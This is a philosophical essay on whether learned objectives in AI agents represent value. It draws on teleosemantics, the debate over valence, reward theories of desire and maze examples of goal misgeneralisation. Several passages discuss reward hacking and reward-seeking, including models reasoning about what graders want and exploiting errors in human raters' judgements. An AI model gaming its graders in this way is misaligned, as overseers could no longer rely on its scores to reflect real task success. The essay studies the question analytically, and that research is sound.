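The call a hen makes when she finds food, for example, has both directive and descriptive content. Its function is to bring her chicks to the food, so it has the directive content, roughly, "come here and eat". Coming feeds them only if there is food where she calls, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here". The call produces the chicks' movement directly, presumably without their forming a belief about food, consulting their desire to eat and inferring what to do. Millikan considers such signals more primitive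 than pure descriptions or pure commands, because an animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure command only by combining it with facts about how to carry it out.

A goal state of this kind could be inaccurate without being inaccurate about value. If the hen calls where there is no food, her call is wrong about where food is, not about whether food is good. Showing that a goal state has a descriptive side is therefore not enough to show that learned objectives can misrepresent value.

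The category may also be too broad. Millikan's account belongs to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that hold that a state's content depends on what it was selected or trained to do. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if the core of these theories is right and simple representations both describe and direct, then every representation does both. The category would then no longer distinguish the hen's call from a belief.

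Signalling models suggest a way to separate the two functions. In a *signalling game*, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who observes only the signal chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. In the simplest games, each state has one suitable act, and the players may settle on a different signal for each state. The signal then identifies the state and the act equally well, so nothing in the model makes it a statement rather than an order. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* points out that David Lewis noticed this in 1969.

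The tie breaks when states and acts don't match one to one. Suppose an animal gives the same alarm call for snakes, fires and falling rocks, and the right response is always to run. Listeners then know what to do but not which danger they face, so the call is more like an order. If a different call is only for snakes, and the right response depends on where the listener is standing, the listener knows the danger but still has to work out what to do, which makes that call more like a report. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply a signalling game to signals within a single organism and conclude that the content of pain is mostly a command.

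### The informational test

In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) use the same idea to argue that valence is imperative. They assume that content arises where one process prepares a signal and another uses it, for instance to produce behaviour. A signal is *indicative*, meaning that it describes, if it reduces uncertainty about the world more than about behaviour. It is imperative if the reverse is true, and it has both kinds of content if it reduces both uncertainties equally.

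They add a test based on where a state occurs in processing. A state closer to sensory input is indicative, and one closer to the production of behaviour is imperative. They regard both tests as fallible evidence, not definitions. Evaluations count as indicative because they can be true or false, so a state without indicative content has no evaluative content either.

Information comes in *bits*, and one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose an agent finds food that is good or bad with equal chance. An internal signal goes high or low, and the agent eats the food or leaves it. In case one, the signal matches the quality of the food 3/4 of the time, and the action always follows the signal. The agent's uncertainty about the food is 1 bit before the signal. Afterwards it is

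−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

The signal therefore carries roughly 0.19 bits of information about the food. It leaves no uncertainty about the action, so it carries 1 bit about the action. In case two, it carries 1 bit about the food and roughly 0.19 bits about the action.

| | Signal matches food | Action follows signal | Bits about the food | Bits about the action | Content suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
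| Case one | 3/4 of the time | always | 0.19 | 1 | imperative |
| Case two | always | 3/4 of the time | 1 | 0.19 | indicative |

In both cases the agent responds correctly to the food 3/4 of the time. An observer who saw only the food and the behaviour couldn't tell the cases apart, so the test requires access to the signal.

Even with that access, the figures have more than one explanation. Case one also fits an unreliable estimate that the agent always acts on. If a faulty sensor reads the temperature correctly three quarters of the time and a heater always follows it, we would normally say the sensor is often wrong, not that it gives commands. Case two also fits a well-timed command that the agent disobeys a quarter of the time.

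This is a serious limitation for anyone asking whether a state can misrepresent. The more often a state is wrong about the world, the less information it carries about it, and so the more it looks like a command, which can't be wrong. Repairing the sensor would turn its reading from an imperative into a state with both kinds of content, even though its role in the system would be the same. The balance of information is therefore useful evidence only alongside an independent account of what the state is for.

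### The dispute over valence

Martínez and Barlassina argue that valence fits the imperative pattern. A pleasant taste makes another bite more likely, and a foul smell makes a person likely to move away, so valence carries much information about behaviour. They argue that it carries little information about the world, citing a 1976 study by G. D. Mower in which people rated how pleasant various temperatures felt while their bodies were at different temperatures. People whose bodies were cold found warmth pleasant and cold unpleasant, and people whose bodies were hot found the reverse. A high rating therefore indicates almost nothing about the temperature of the surroundings or of the person.

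Valence does indicate something about the combination of the two temperatures. Suppose that body and surroundings are each equally likely to be hot or cold, and that the surroundings feel pleasant exactly when the two differ. Valence then carries one bit of information about whether they differ, and none about either temperature alone. Martínez and Barlassina anticipate this reply. They object that "a cold body in warm surroundings or a hot body in cool surroundings" is just a list of unrelated conditions, and that cognitive science shouldn't explain a mental state by supposing that it represents such a list. The command "more of this", by contrast, is the same in every case.

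But all the conditions on the list tend to bring the body back towards its normal temperature, which is close to what Carruthers means by adaptive value. The study shows that valence is a poor guide to temperature, but not that it is a poor guide to what helps the body. The dispute is then about whether the fit between an organism's needs and its surroundings counts as part of the world that the signal represents.

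Martínez and Barlassina's next step is an example about decisions, in which a hungry person gets +5 units of pleasantness from imagining an apple and +1 from imagining water, while a thirsty person gets −1 and +10. Together, these numbers determine which item the person picks. They also depend on so many internal factors, including attitudes to risk and delay, that they carry little information about the apple. Since the brain has to combine all these factors first, valence appears late in processing, which the other test counts as a sign of imperative content. But the apple's +5 leads to eating the apple only if no other option scores higher, and one would expect the same of an estimate of value.

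Learning can also be described either way. Suppose Pablo expects a carambola to be delicious, finds it dull, and is less keen to eat one next time. On Carruthers's view he has lowered a stored evaluation, while imperativists would say he has weakened a stored command. Martínez and Barlassina support the imperativist reading with a model from neuroscience in which valence reflects whether an action brings an agent closer to its goals, which makes the agent's later behaviour easy to predict. But there is a right answer to whether an action brings the agent closer to its goals, so the model doesn't rule out an evaluative reading.

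Carruthers argues that valence represents adaptive value because it carries information about it. If so, imperativists can claim at most that valence both describes and directs. He then argues that representing value is enough to explain decisions and learning, so there is no need to add a command. Martínez and Barlassina's argument answers this challenge, but it succeeds only if valence carries little information about value.

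Carruthers also argues from neuroscience that if valence were a command, we would expect to find it in the brain regions that plan movements or maintain goals. Positive valence instead involves the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, which researchers believe encodes the value of outcomes. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "get more of this" is neither an instruction to move in a particular way nor an intention. The marathon runner's pain commands less running, but the intention to finish stays the same. They add that "value" in neuroscience may be only a measure of preference, and philosophers disagree about whether preferences are evaluations. This answers the objection but makes imperativism's prediction about where to find valence in the brain less definite.

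Another objection is that people find it hard not to look at a gruesome accident. If the unpleasantness were a command to have less of the experience, it should make them look away. On Carruthers's view, bad things attract attention because they are important to know about. An imperativist could say that curiosity overrides the command, but this does not as easily explain why the unpleasantness itself seems to draw people's attention.

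Imperativists have counterexamples of their own. In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina (2020) imagines a saint whom villagers are celebrating for saving them. Her pride represents her and her deeds as good, yet it feels unpleasant because she believes a servant of God should be humble. Barlassina explains the unpleasantness by proposing that the pride contains the command "less of me". Carruthers explains it with two evaluations, in which her deeds seem good to her and her pride seems bad. Barlassina objects that she should then feel a mixture of pleasure and displeasure, but she feels no pleasure at all. The case can't settle much, because it depends on how an imaginary person feels.

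Barlassina's other cases include a man who wakes up miserable about nothing in particular. Carruthers replies that even such moods are often directed at something, since to a depressed person nothing seems good, and that fact itself seems bad. *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) instead criticizes imperative theories of pain, arguing that they cannot identify a command that is both necessary and sufficient for pain.

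### A critic's estimates and a policy's scores

This debate is about people and other animals, so applying it to AI agents extends it. A small maze shows what the informational test would suggest. A corridor has five squares with cheese in the middle one, and the agent is equally likely to start on any of the other four. It always walks straight to the cheese. With a discount of 0.9, the squares beside the cheese have a value of 1 and the end squares have a value of 0.9.

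An accurate critic's estimate carries 1 bit of information about the return, since it separates the near squares from the far ones. It carries no information about whether the agent will go left or right, so the estimate is indicative on the informational test. It is natural to call an estimate of 0.5 for an end square inaccurate, and calling it a badly designed command would leave out what was wrong with it. This supports the view that critics have states that can misrepresent, but they may misrepresent only the return.

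Prediction errors look more like commands. In an agent with an actor and a critic, a positive error leads the training procedure to make the agent more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, as if the procedure were obeying the command "more of this". The same error indicates that the critic's old estimate was too low, so it is a good candidate for a signal that both describes and directs. According to Carruthers, Nicholas Shea argues that such errors represent other representations.

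The actor produces *action scores*, numbers that determine how likely the agent is to make each move. Suppose the scores favour the correct direction equally strongly from every square, and the agent always makes the move with the higher score. The scores then carry 1 bit about the next move and none about the return, which suggests that they are imperative. But they also carry 1 bit about which side the cheese is on. If the position of the cheese is the relevant fact about the world, the test suggests that the scores are both descriptive and imperative. Neither result suggests that they are evaluative.

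Goal states may not even be commands. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes representations that direct behaviour from *triggers*, which reliably cause one particular behaviour. A nerve cell firing in the spinal cord, for instance, can make a muscle contract without representing an order to contract. For Ward, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Activity in an animal's premotor cortex, for example, can lead the animal to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions.

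By this standard, a high score for "left" is a trigger, because it only causes a move to the left. A better candidate for a command would be a state earlier in the network that brings the agent to the cheese from either side. Ward also requires that detailed changes to the state produce detailed changes in the outcome. Researchers could test this by steering the agent: if they altered the state to pick out another square, the agent should go there from wherever it started.

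Trained networks raise a further problem for the informational test. If a network computes without randomness, its inputs determine all of its internal states, so no internal state can carry more information about the action than about the inputs as a whole. Even the scores that directly select a move would never count as purely imperative if the test measured them against all the inputs. Martínez and Barlassina avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty from the standpoint of the mechanism that uses the state, given the information it already has. In a trained network, researchers would have to decide which later layers counted as that mechanism, and different choices could produce different results. The test based on processing stage is no more decisive for a state halfway through the network, which is equally far from the input and the output.

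## The view that goal-directed behaviour needs no representation of value

An agent might pursue an outcome skilfully without any state that represents the outcome as good. In that case its learned objective could not misrepresent value, because nothing in the agent would represent value at all.

### Wanting as a disposition to act

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of a common theory of desire, on which wanting something means being inclined to do whatever would achieve it if one's beliefs were true. The theory mentions neither goodness nor commands. Someone who wants tea and believes it is in the cupboard goes to the cupboard. If the tea is in a drawer, the belief is false, but the desire is not mistaken. A maze agent would want cheese in this sense if it headed for wherever its other states represented the cheese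 as being.

Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but doesn't seem to want the radios on. The case is a well-known objection to the theory that desiring something is being disposed to bring it about. It counts less against the view that goal-directed behaviour needs no representation of value, because the man also illustrates how an agent could reliably pursue an outcome while representing nothing as good.

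A better objection is that capable agents have to choose between outcomes. An agent disposed both to fetch cheese and to avoid cats must decide how much risk a piece of cheese is worth. It could do this with a shared measure of value, but not with a bare list of dispositions.

### Wanting as what drives learning

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Tim Schroeder add something other than an evaluation to the disposition. On their *reward theory*, as Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to want something for its own sake is to be organised so that it counts as a reward. In this technical sense, something is a reward for a person if registering it helps to produce a brain signal that reinforces the behaviour leading up to it. For example, a novice dancer, Juan, steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If the smile sets off a learning signal, Juan wants the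 smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. He still wants it when he is asleep, because the desire consists in how his brain is wired, not in any momentary activity.

The brain's reward system tracks both the reward a person is receiving now and the reward they can expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part of the system that handles received reward. This part can't be wrong about how much reward the person is getting, because its activity is what makes something rewarding for them. So on this theory, desires are neither true nor false.

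Pober objects that the reward theory attributes the wrong desires to people. In one example, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. He buys one, his mouth waters, and he finds it far too sweet. In another, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The theory seems to imply that Homer didn't want the bar and that Marge had wanted frog legs all along. Its defenders can describe the desires differently. Perhaps Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober finds this description less natural but doesn't base the case against the theory on that.

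The main argument is that desires are supposed to cause people to go and get things, but activity in the received-reward part comes only once they have them. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first, the learning signal came when they received the juice. Once they had learned the task, it came when the light blinked, and the juice produced no signal. Pober concludes that to want something is to *expect*, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding.

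This is a good argument about the momentary urge that makes a monkey reach for a lever, but it is less conclusive about lasting desires. The wiring that makes juice rewarding explains why the light came to matter to the monkey, so it can help explain the reaching even if it isn't active before the monkey reaches.

Pober's revision allows desires to be mistaken, because an expectation can be false, as Homer's was. Addictive drugs flood the reward system with dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, and the system then keeps overestimating how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra motivation as an addition to the addict's desire, whereas Pober treats it as part of the desire itself. Pober accepts that desires and beliefs differ in direction of fit, but argues that the difference lies in how people should use the two states, which may have the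 same content. The mistakes Pober describes are about reward, and they are mistakes about value only if being rewarding is a way of being good.

Neither version was designed for AI agents, and the original fits them badly. In the agent that hoarded keys, opening chests drove learning and picking up keys did not. If the training procedure counts as part of the agent, the reward theory implies that the agent wanted open chests, even while it collected keys it could never use. Once training stopped, nothing drove learning, so on the theory the agent arguably wanted nothing. Pober's version allows that the agent wanted keys, provided its critic had learned to predict reward from them. But a learned objective depends on what steers an agent's behaviour, which can differ from what drove its learning.

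### Learning what to do without learning what things are worth

Many neuroscientists have assumed that brains choose by giving each option a value on a single scale, a "common currency", and comparing the values. Researchers often attribute this process to the orbitofrontal cortex. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv dispute that brains choose this way. By "value" they mean the worth of a particular item on a scale that applies to everything, a narrower concept than the expected return from a situation.

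They propose that brains often learn policies directly. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor trained by a critic only has to learn which action to take, so it may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The agent behaves perfectly, but the weights don't encode that the second action is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic doesn't contain this information either, since it estimates the value of the situation rather than of each action.

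An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in 2015 suggests that people sometimes learn in a similar way. Participants learned which option in one pair brought rewards more often, and which option in another pair brought punishments less often. When they then chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer the less punishing option to the less rewarding one, even though the first could only bring losses and the second sometimes brought gains. This preference is hard to explain if they had learned what each option was worth, but makes sense if they had learned which option to choose and which to avoid within each pair.

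Hayden and Niv also suggest how people can choose between unlike things without giving each an overall score. Someone looking for a flat, for example, can compare rents, then locations if the rents are similar. Such shortcuts predict many of the oddities in people's choices, including cases where they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale of value allows. In one early study, brain cells that seem to encode value responded strongly to an option when the alternative was worse and weakly when it was better, which looks more like a preference than a measure of worth. Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. Cells that encode value should respond to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together as they do to a single offer of 0.2. They knew of no study that had tried this.

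These findings are a serious problem for the idea of a common currency, but an agent can represent value without one. A state that represents one option as better than another is evaluative even if it has no meaning outside that comparison, and it can be wrong. Palminteri's participants arguably made this kind of error when they treated the better option in a bad pair as if it were good. Hayden and Niv also accept that brains can calculate values when they need to, and the critic in their example estimates expected reward throughout learning. They show that an agent can act well without consulting values, which is weaker than showing that it represents none.

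### Whether reward becomes the aim

It is tempting to think that an agent trained on reward must end up representing reward, or at least whatever the reward measures. Turner (2022) argues against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about methods that adjust a policy directly. In the simplest of these methods, after each run, the procedure makes a change of this form for each action taken:

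change in weights = step size × return × direction that makes the action more likely

A high return produces a large change in the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and a return of zero produces none. The network doesn't need to receive the return as an input. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent, and concludes from this process that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward, and that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is.

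Suppose an agent earns reward by putting rubbish in a bin in a blue room. It could in principle have learned to act for the sake of reward or for the sake of blue walls. Turner sees no reason to take the first possibility more seriously than the second, because training strengthened whatever led the agent to pick up rubbish. Selecting agents for high reward also selects them for anything that reliably accompanies reward.

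In a comment on Turner's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that reward and blue walls are not equivalent. If an agent understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that policy over time. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that this advantage is likely when people score the agent. Their judgements contain small errors, so an agent that predicts those judgements can almost always score slightly higher than one that just does the task.

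A network can also learn a procedure aimed at reward even if the training method contains no such procedure. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, gives the example of a task in which the best choice sometimes changes without warning. A network might learn to switch choices after five failures in a row. This rule may amount to estimating the probability that the best choice has changed and choosing what maximises reward given that estimate, although the training method includes neither step.

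The evidence from recent language models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that several leading models have reasoned explicitly during training about what their graders want, without special prompting. Turner answers, in a later essay on "reward hacking" (getting high scores in ways the designers didn't intend), that a model's main motive is unclear even when its reasoning mentions reward. One commenter on that essay suggests that such models want to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant.

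Christiano's reply makes it risky to assume that capable agents won't aim at reward. But given Turner's mechanism, one still can't infer that a network represents outcomes as good from the fact that high reward followed them in training. The mechanism doesn't rule out such representations either, because the computations that training strengthens could include evaluations.

### Values in how an agent divides up possibilities

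Even an agent that represents value might not keep all of it in one place. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that part of what people value lies in how they sort actions and outcomes into options. In one example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but when she plans dinner she still asks, "Meat or dairy?" If she had asked, "Spicy or not?", she might have eaten something else. Aronowitz considers Masha ambivalent because her old values survive in how she divides up the possibilities.

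These divisions can matter as much as explicit values do. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza cares about birds and is buying windows. Suppose the shop stocks equal numbers of four types, which kill the following numbers of birds each year:

| | Transparent coating | Visible coating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pane | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Double-pane | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| **Average** | 9 | 2 | |

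If Hamza asks only whether to buy single-pane or double-pane windows, he chooses double-pane and can expect 5 bird deaths a year. If he had asked about the coating, he could have reduced that to 2. He values birds equally in both cases, and he may even know that coatings matter.

One could say that the problem is with Hamza's categories rather than his values. Aronowitz accepts something like this for certain artificial agents. Suppose engineers build a robot to get through hedge mazes and choose its categories by how much reward it can earn with them, minus a penalty for the computation they require. The categories then reflect the reward and add nothing to it. People's categories also come from language, culture and their own past. In one study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event seemed to begin. The French speakers were more likely to press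 it when someone changed direction, which French tends to mark with a new verb. Aronowitz concludes that people's categories are part of what they value, because those categories contain information about value that people's current rewards don't explain.

The argument's weak point is the inference that something is a value because it has another source. A habit of marking events where one's language changes verbs doesn't seem to be a way of caring about anything. Masha's case is more persuasive, but Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's former values persist in their present categories. It would also be natural for Masha to call her question a leftover habit and drop it once she noticed it.

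If Aronowitz is right, a researcher who found a network's value signal would have found only part of what it values. Another part would lie in the categories it uses, and language models may resemble people here, since they learn many of their categories from text before any training on reward. This part would be hard to call inaccurate, because a question like "Meat or dairy?" can be unhelpful but not false.

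### Whether there are goals to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals are objective features of agents. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be seeking that piece, any cheese, cheese right now or relief from hunger. One can always add detail to the description of a goal, and it is hard to say in general which description is correct. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

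But experiments can rule out many of these descriptions. Brown and Young used mazes with two objects to distinguish a preference for shape from a preference for colour. Some details will always remain open, but others can be settled, just as Norway's coastline is longer than Belgium's at any reasonable scale, even though the length of each depends on how finely one measures it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found inside a network, because the same goal may take a different form in each system and may depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse that is aware only of seeking something yellow may in fact be seeking cheese. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They trained probes to tell from a network's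 raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks don't encode goals directly.

A network's weights stay fixed after training, whereas its activity changes with each input, and what the network computes can be easier to read from its activity than from its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It multiplies by 6 if the weights are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3, and by −6 if they are 2 and −3 or −2 and 3. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the two weights with a cut-off, cannot separate the first two networks from the last two. Their activity does separate them, because an input of 1 produces either 6 or −6. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply the weights, but the right combination becomes harder to find as networks grow.

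The result is therefore weak evidence about probes of activity, which researchers usually fit to one network at a time. The work that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise also used activity. The weights in their test determined how each network sorted points, so running a network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the probes. A network that sorts points isn't pursuing an outcome, so its task is a goal only in a weak sense. The test does support a narrower claim, that a probe trained on some networks may not work on others that do the same thing.

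Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence from biology is more relevant. They cite a 2024 study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracked how far the animal had got through a task, and take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. But progress is defined relative to a goal, so such a signal may still carry information about the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept some measurement, and they recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with several agents.

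### What language models represent, and what they want

Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about finding representations in activity. They take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Several of their examples come from a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello.

| Condition | Evidence |
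|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes read the state of each square from the Othello network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent |
| The states affect behaviour | Editing the activity that encodes the board changes which moves the network predicts |
| The states support something like ordinary reasoning | The network can predict permitted moves on boards that no real game could reach |
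| Relations between the states mirror relations between things | Language models' states for colour words partly match people's judgements of which colours are similar |
| A selection process gave the states their function | Training keeps the weights that reduce errors in prediction |

The third condition has the weakest support. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the Othello network seems to rely partly on a large collection of narrow rules, and that language models fail some simple variants of logic puzzles. The first two conditions provide a good answer to the objection that researchers merely read representations into a network, because editing the encoded board changes what the Othello network does.

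Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about desires. Language models can write software over many steps, testing their code and changing plans when something fails, which is naturally explained by a desire to finish the job. But small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to attribute one stable goal to the model. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own desires, or all of them serve a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. A model's apparent goals may also be a mixture produced by different stages of training and by its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein add that users set these goals, though this seems less important, since people often come to want what someone else has asked them to do. They conclude that whether language models have desires is an open question. Cappelen and Dever (2025),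 in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

Even if language models have desires, they may not represent value. On *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, a model could want to finish a program without having any particular kind of internal state. Other philosophers think a desire requires an internal state with the right content and role. Researchers have found activity in language models that tracks how well a task is going or what the model prefers, and this activity is a candidate for such a state. The evidence from Othello is about how a network represents the board. If the network's activity encodes a white disc where there is a black one, it is wrong about the board, which is different from being wrong about whether winning is good.

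## What a representation of value would be about

A goal state can misrepresent value only if something determines what the state is about. Suppose an agent learned in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. Researchers then move the cheese to the middle, and the agent runs to the empty corner. On the square beside the corner, one of its internal states takes the value 1, as it did in training. Whether that 1 is an error depends on what it represents, and there are several candidates.

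### Return, reward and what the designers want

If the 1 is an estimate of expected return, it is wrong, because the agent is about to enter the corner and get nothing. Researchers could find the error by starting the agent on that square many times and averaging its rewards.

But expected return depends on how the agent behaves, and this agent ignores the cheese. Unless its route to the corner crosses the cheese, the expected return from the square beside the cheese is also 0. A perfectly accurate critic would rate that square no higher than the others. So an agent could estimate its return correctly from every square and still contain nothing that represents the cheese as worth reaching.

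Whether a value estimate is true also depends on which rewards count. Engineers usually stop giving rewards when they deploy an agent. If only the rewards actually given count, every positive estimate becomes false at deployment, even though nothing in the agent or the maze has changed. It seems better to count the rewards that the training rule would have given. Even then, as *Reward Function Design* points out, a value function trained to approximate reward will stop matching it in unfamiliar conditions.

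Perhaps the state is instead about the reward signal, the number that arrives when the agent enters the next square. This error takes one step to find, since the state predicts 1 and the agent gets 0. But the signal can't be wrong, so on this reading an agent can be mistaken about what brings reward but not about what should bring it. If a bug produces a reward of 1 for bumping into a wall, an agent that comes to value bumping into walls has made no mistake. Rusanen and colleagues note that two agents in the same physical world may have different reward functions, neither more accurate than the other.

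The designers wanted an agent that fetches cheese and would say that this one has got that wrong, which anyone could check by asking them, at least where they have made up their minds. It is harder to explain why a state in a small maze network would be about their wishes. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about how to interpret neural networks, compares a language model's false statements with false sentences in Wikipedia, which misrepresent things only through the people who read and write them. For a state to misrepresent by the system's own standards, its content must not depend on an interpreter.

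Some AI systems have a closer connection to people's wishes. Engineers often train a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which of a language model's answers human reviewers would prefer. If the reward model gives a high score to an answer the reviewers would dislike, it seems to be wrong about what they want, because it was trained to predict their preferences.

### What training selected a state to do

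The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever causes it, but then a state could never misrepresent anything. In an example from the dialogue, a network has a pattern of activity for horses, and a picture of a cow at night also triggers it. If causes fix content, the pattern means "horse or cow at night", so it represents the cow correctly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes another problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. When a dog causes activity in someone's brain, so do the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina, and the theory gives no reason to say that the activity represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

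Teleosemantics appeals to function instead. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping malfunctions. Similarly, if a pattern of activity persists because it indicated horses, its function is to indicate horses, and it malfunctions when a cow sets it off.

Learning, like evolution, could give states functions. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, treat reinforcement as a form of selection. A rat comes to press a lever more often than it tries alternatives because food followed earlier presses, much as a trait spreads because it helped earlier animals. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same idea to language model training. Engineers choose what to train for, but they don't decide what each internal state should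 mean, so the functions that states get from training need not depend on anyone's interpretation.

Language models are usually trained in several stages, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses these stages to determine what counts as success. The model first learns to predict the next word or part of a word, and may then learn to write answers that a reward model scores highly. A state that survived the first stage because it helped predict text might survive the second because it helps earn high scores. Its function might then change, as the function of penguins' limbs changed from flying to swimming.

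In the maze, teleosemantics supports reading a critic's estimates as being about expected return, because training keeps adjusting them towards the rewards that follow and so selects for estimates that match those rewards. But in the actor, training preserves whatever states lead to rewarded moves, and a state could do that by registering where the cheese is without registering how much reward it brings. If a yellow sponge set off such a state, the agent would misrepresent the sponge as cheese without representing anything as good.

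One commenter on the dialogue objects that error has nothing to do with selection. On this view, activating the horse pattern for a cow is a mistake if it leads the network to predict brown fur when a torch would reveal black and white patches. This is a good practical test, and it doesn't require knowing how the network was trained. But a prediction also has content, so the test assumes that something already makes it a prediction about fur.

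A better-known objection is *Swampman*, an exact replica of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. It has no history of selection, so on teleosemantic theories it has no thoughts, even though the original person's friends would notice no difference. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, who defends such a theory, accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content at first. The objection matters less in practice for AI systems, because capable networks don't arise by chance. But it raises the question of whether identical networks with different histories could differ in what they represent.

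### Why reinforcement learning might yield goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that many AI systems, like hearts, have functions but no goals. On his view, reinforcement learning gives a system goals, whereas *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, gives it only functions.

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of agency. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. It has a visual state that correlates with the presence of red pellets, and it learns to peck when it is in that state partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets the same conditions but doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Training links a pattern of activity in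 the network to the label "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas.

Butlin proposes that an agent is a system that learns to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode of interaction. The goal belongs to the whole system, although its parts can have functions. DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games, learns in this way. Its moves affect what appears on the screen, and its only feedback is the change in its score, so it has to learn that a move that scores nothing now may lead to a position where it can score highly. AlexNet's label for one picture, by contrast, has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training takes no account of where its outputs lead.

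The maze agent has a goal on Butlin's account because training made it more likely to take steps that earned no reward but brought it closer to the cheese. It keeps that goal after training stops, because its moves still result from this kind of learning. But if engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy the agent's every move, Butlin would deny that the copy had a goal. The distinction doesn't help predict what the two networks will do, but for Butlin it determines whether there is a goal by which to judge them.

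Butlin also denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. Reinforcement learning on whole answers seems to change this, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

This is a plausible account of why the maze agent can succeed or fail, but it doesn't show that the agent can misrepresent value. Butlin ties an agent's goal to greater cumulative reward. By that standard the agent in the empty corner has failed, but it could fail this way without representing anything as good. Its learned objective may also differ from its goal in Butlin's sense. If Turner is right that training on reward needn't make reward an agent's aim, every internal state of this agent might direct it to the corner.

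### Cheese or corner

The cheese was always in the corner during training, so whenever tracking the cheese helped the agent, tracking the corner would have helped too, and vice versa. Teleosemantics therefore doesn't determine which of the two the agent's state is about.

Fodor raised the same problem about frogs, which catch flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. If nearly all such things in a frog's habitat are flies, natural selection would favour detecting flies and detecting small, dark, moving things equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why the heart's function is pumping and not thumping. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because flies triggered the frog's response by being small, dark and moving, and made it useful by being nutritious.

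Karen Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition, because the frog's visual system never had one. Ruth Millikan looks instead at what has to be true for a state to be useful to the processes that rely on it. She applies this to bacteria with internal magnets that guide them down to water without oxygen. The mechanisms that use the magnets help the bacteria only if the magnets point towards less oxygen, whether or not that is also magnetic north.

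Suppose tests show that the agent's state responds only to the corner. On Neander's principle, the state represents the corner. On Millikan's, it plausibly represents the cheese, because the training rule gave reward for cheese, and running to the corner led to reward only when the cheese was there.

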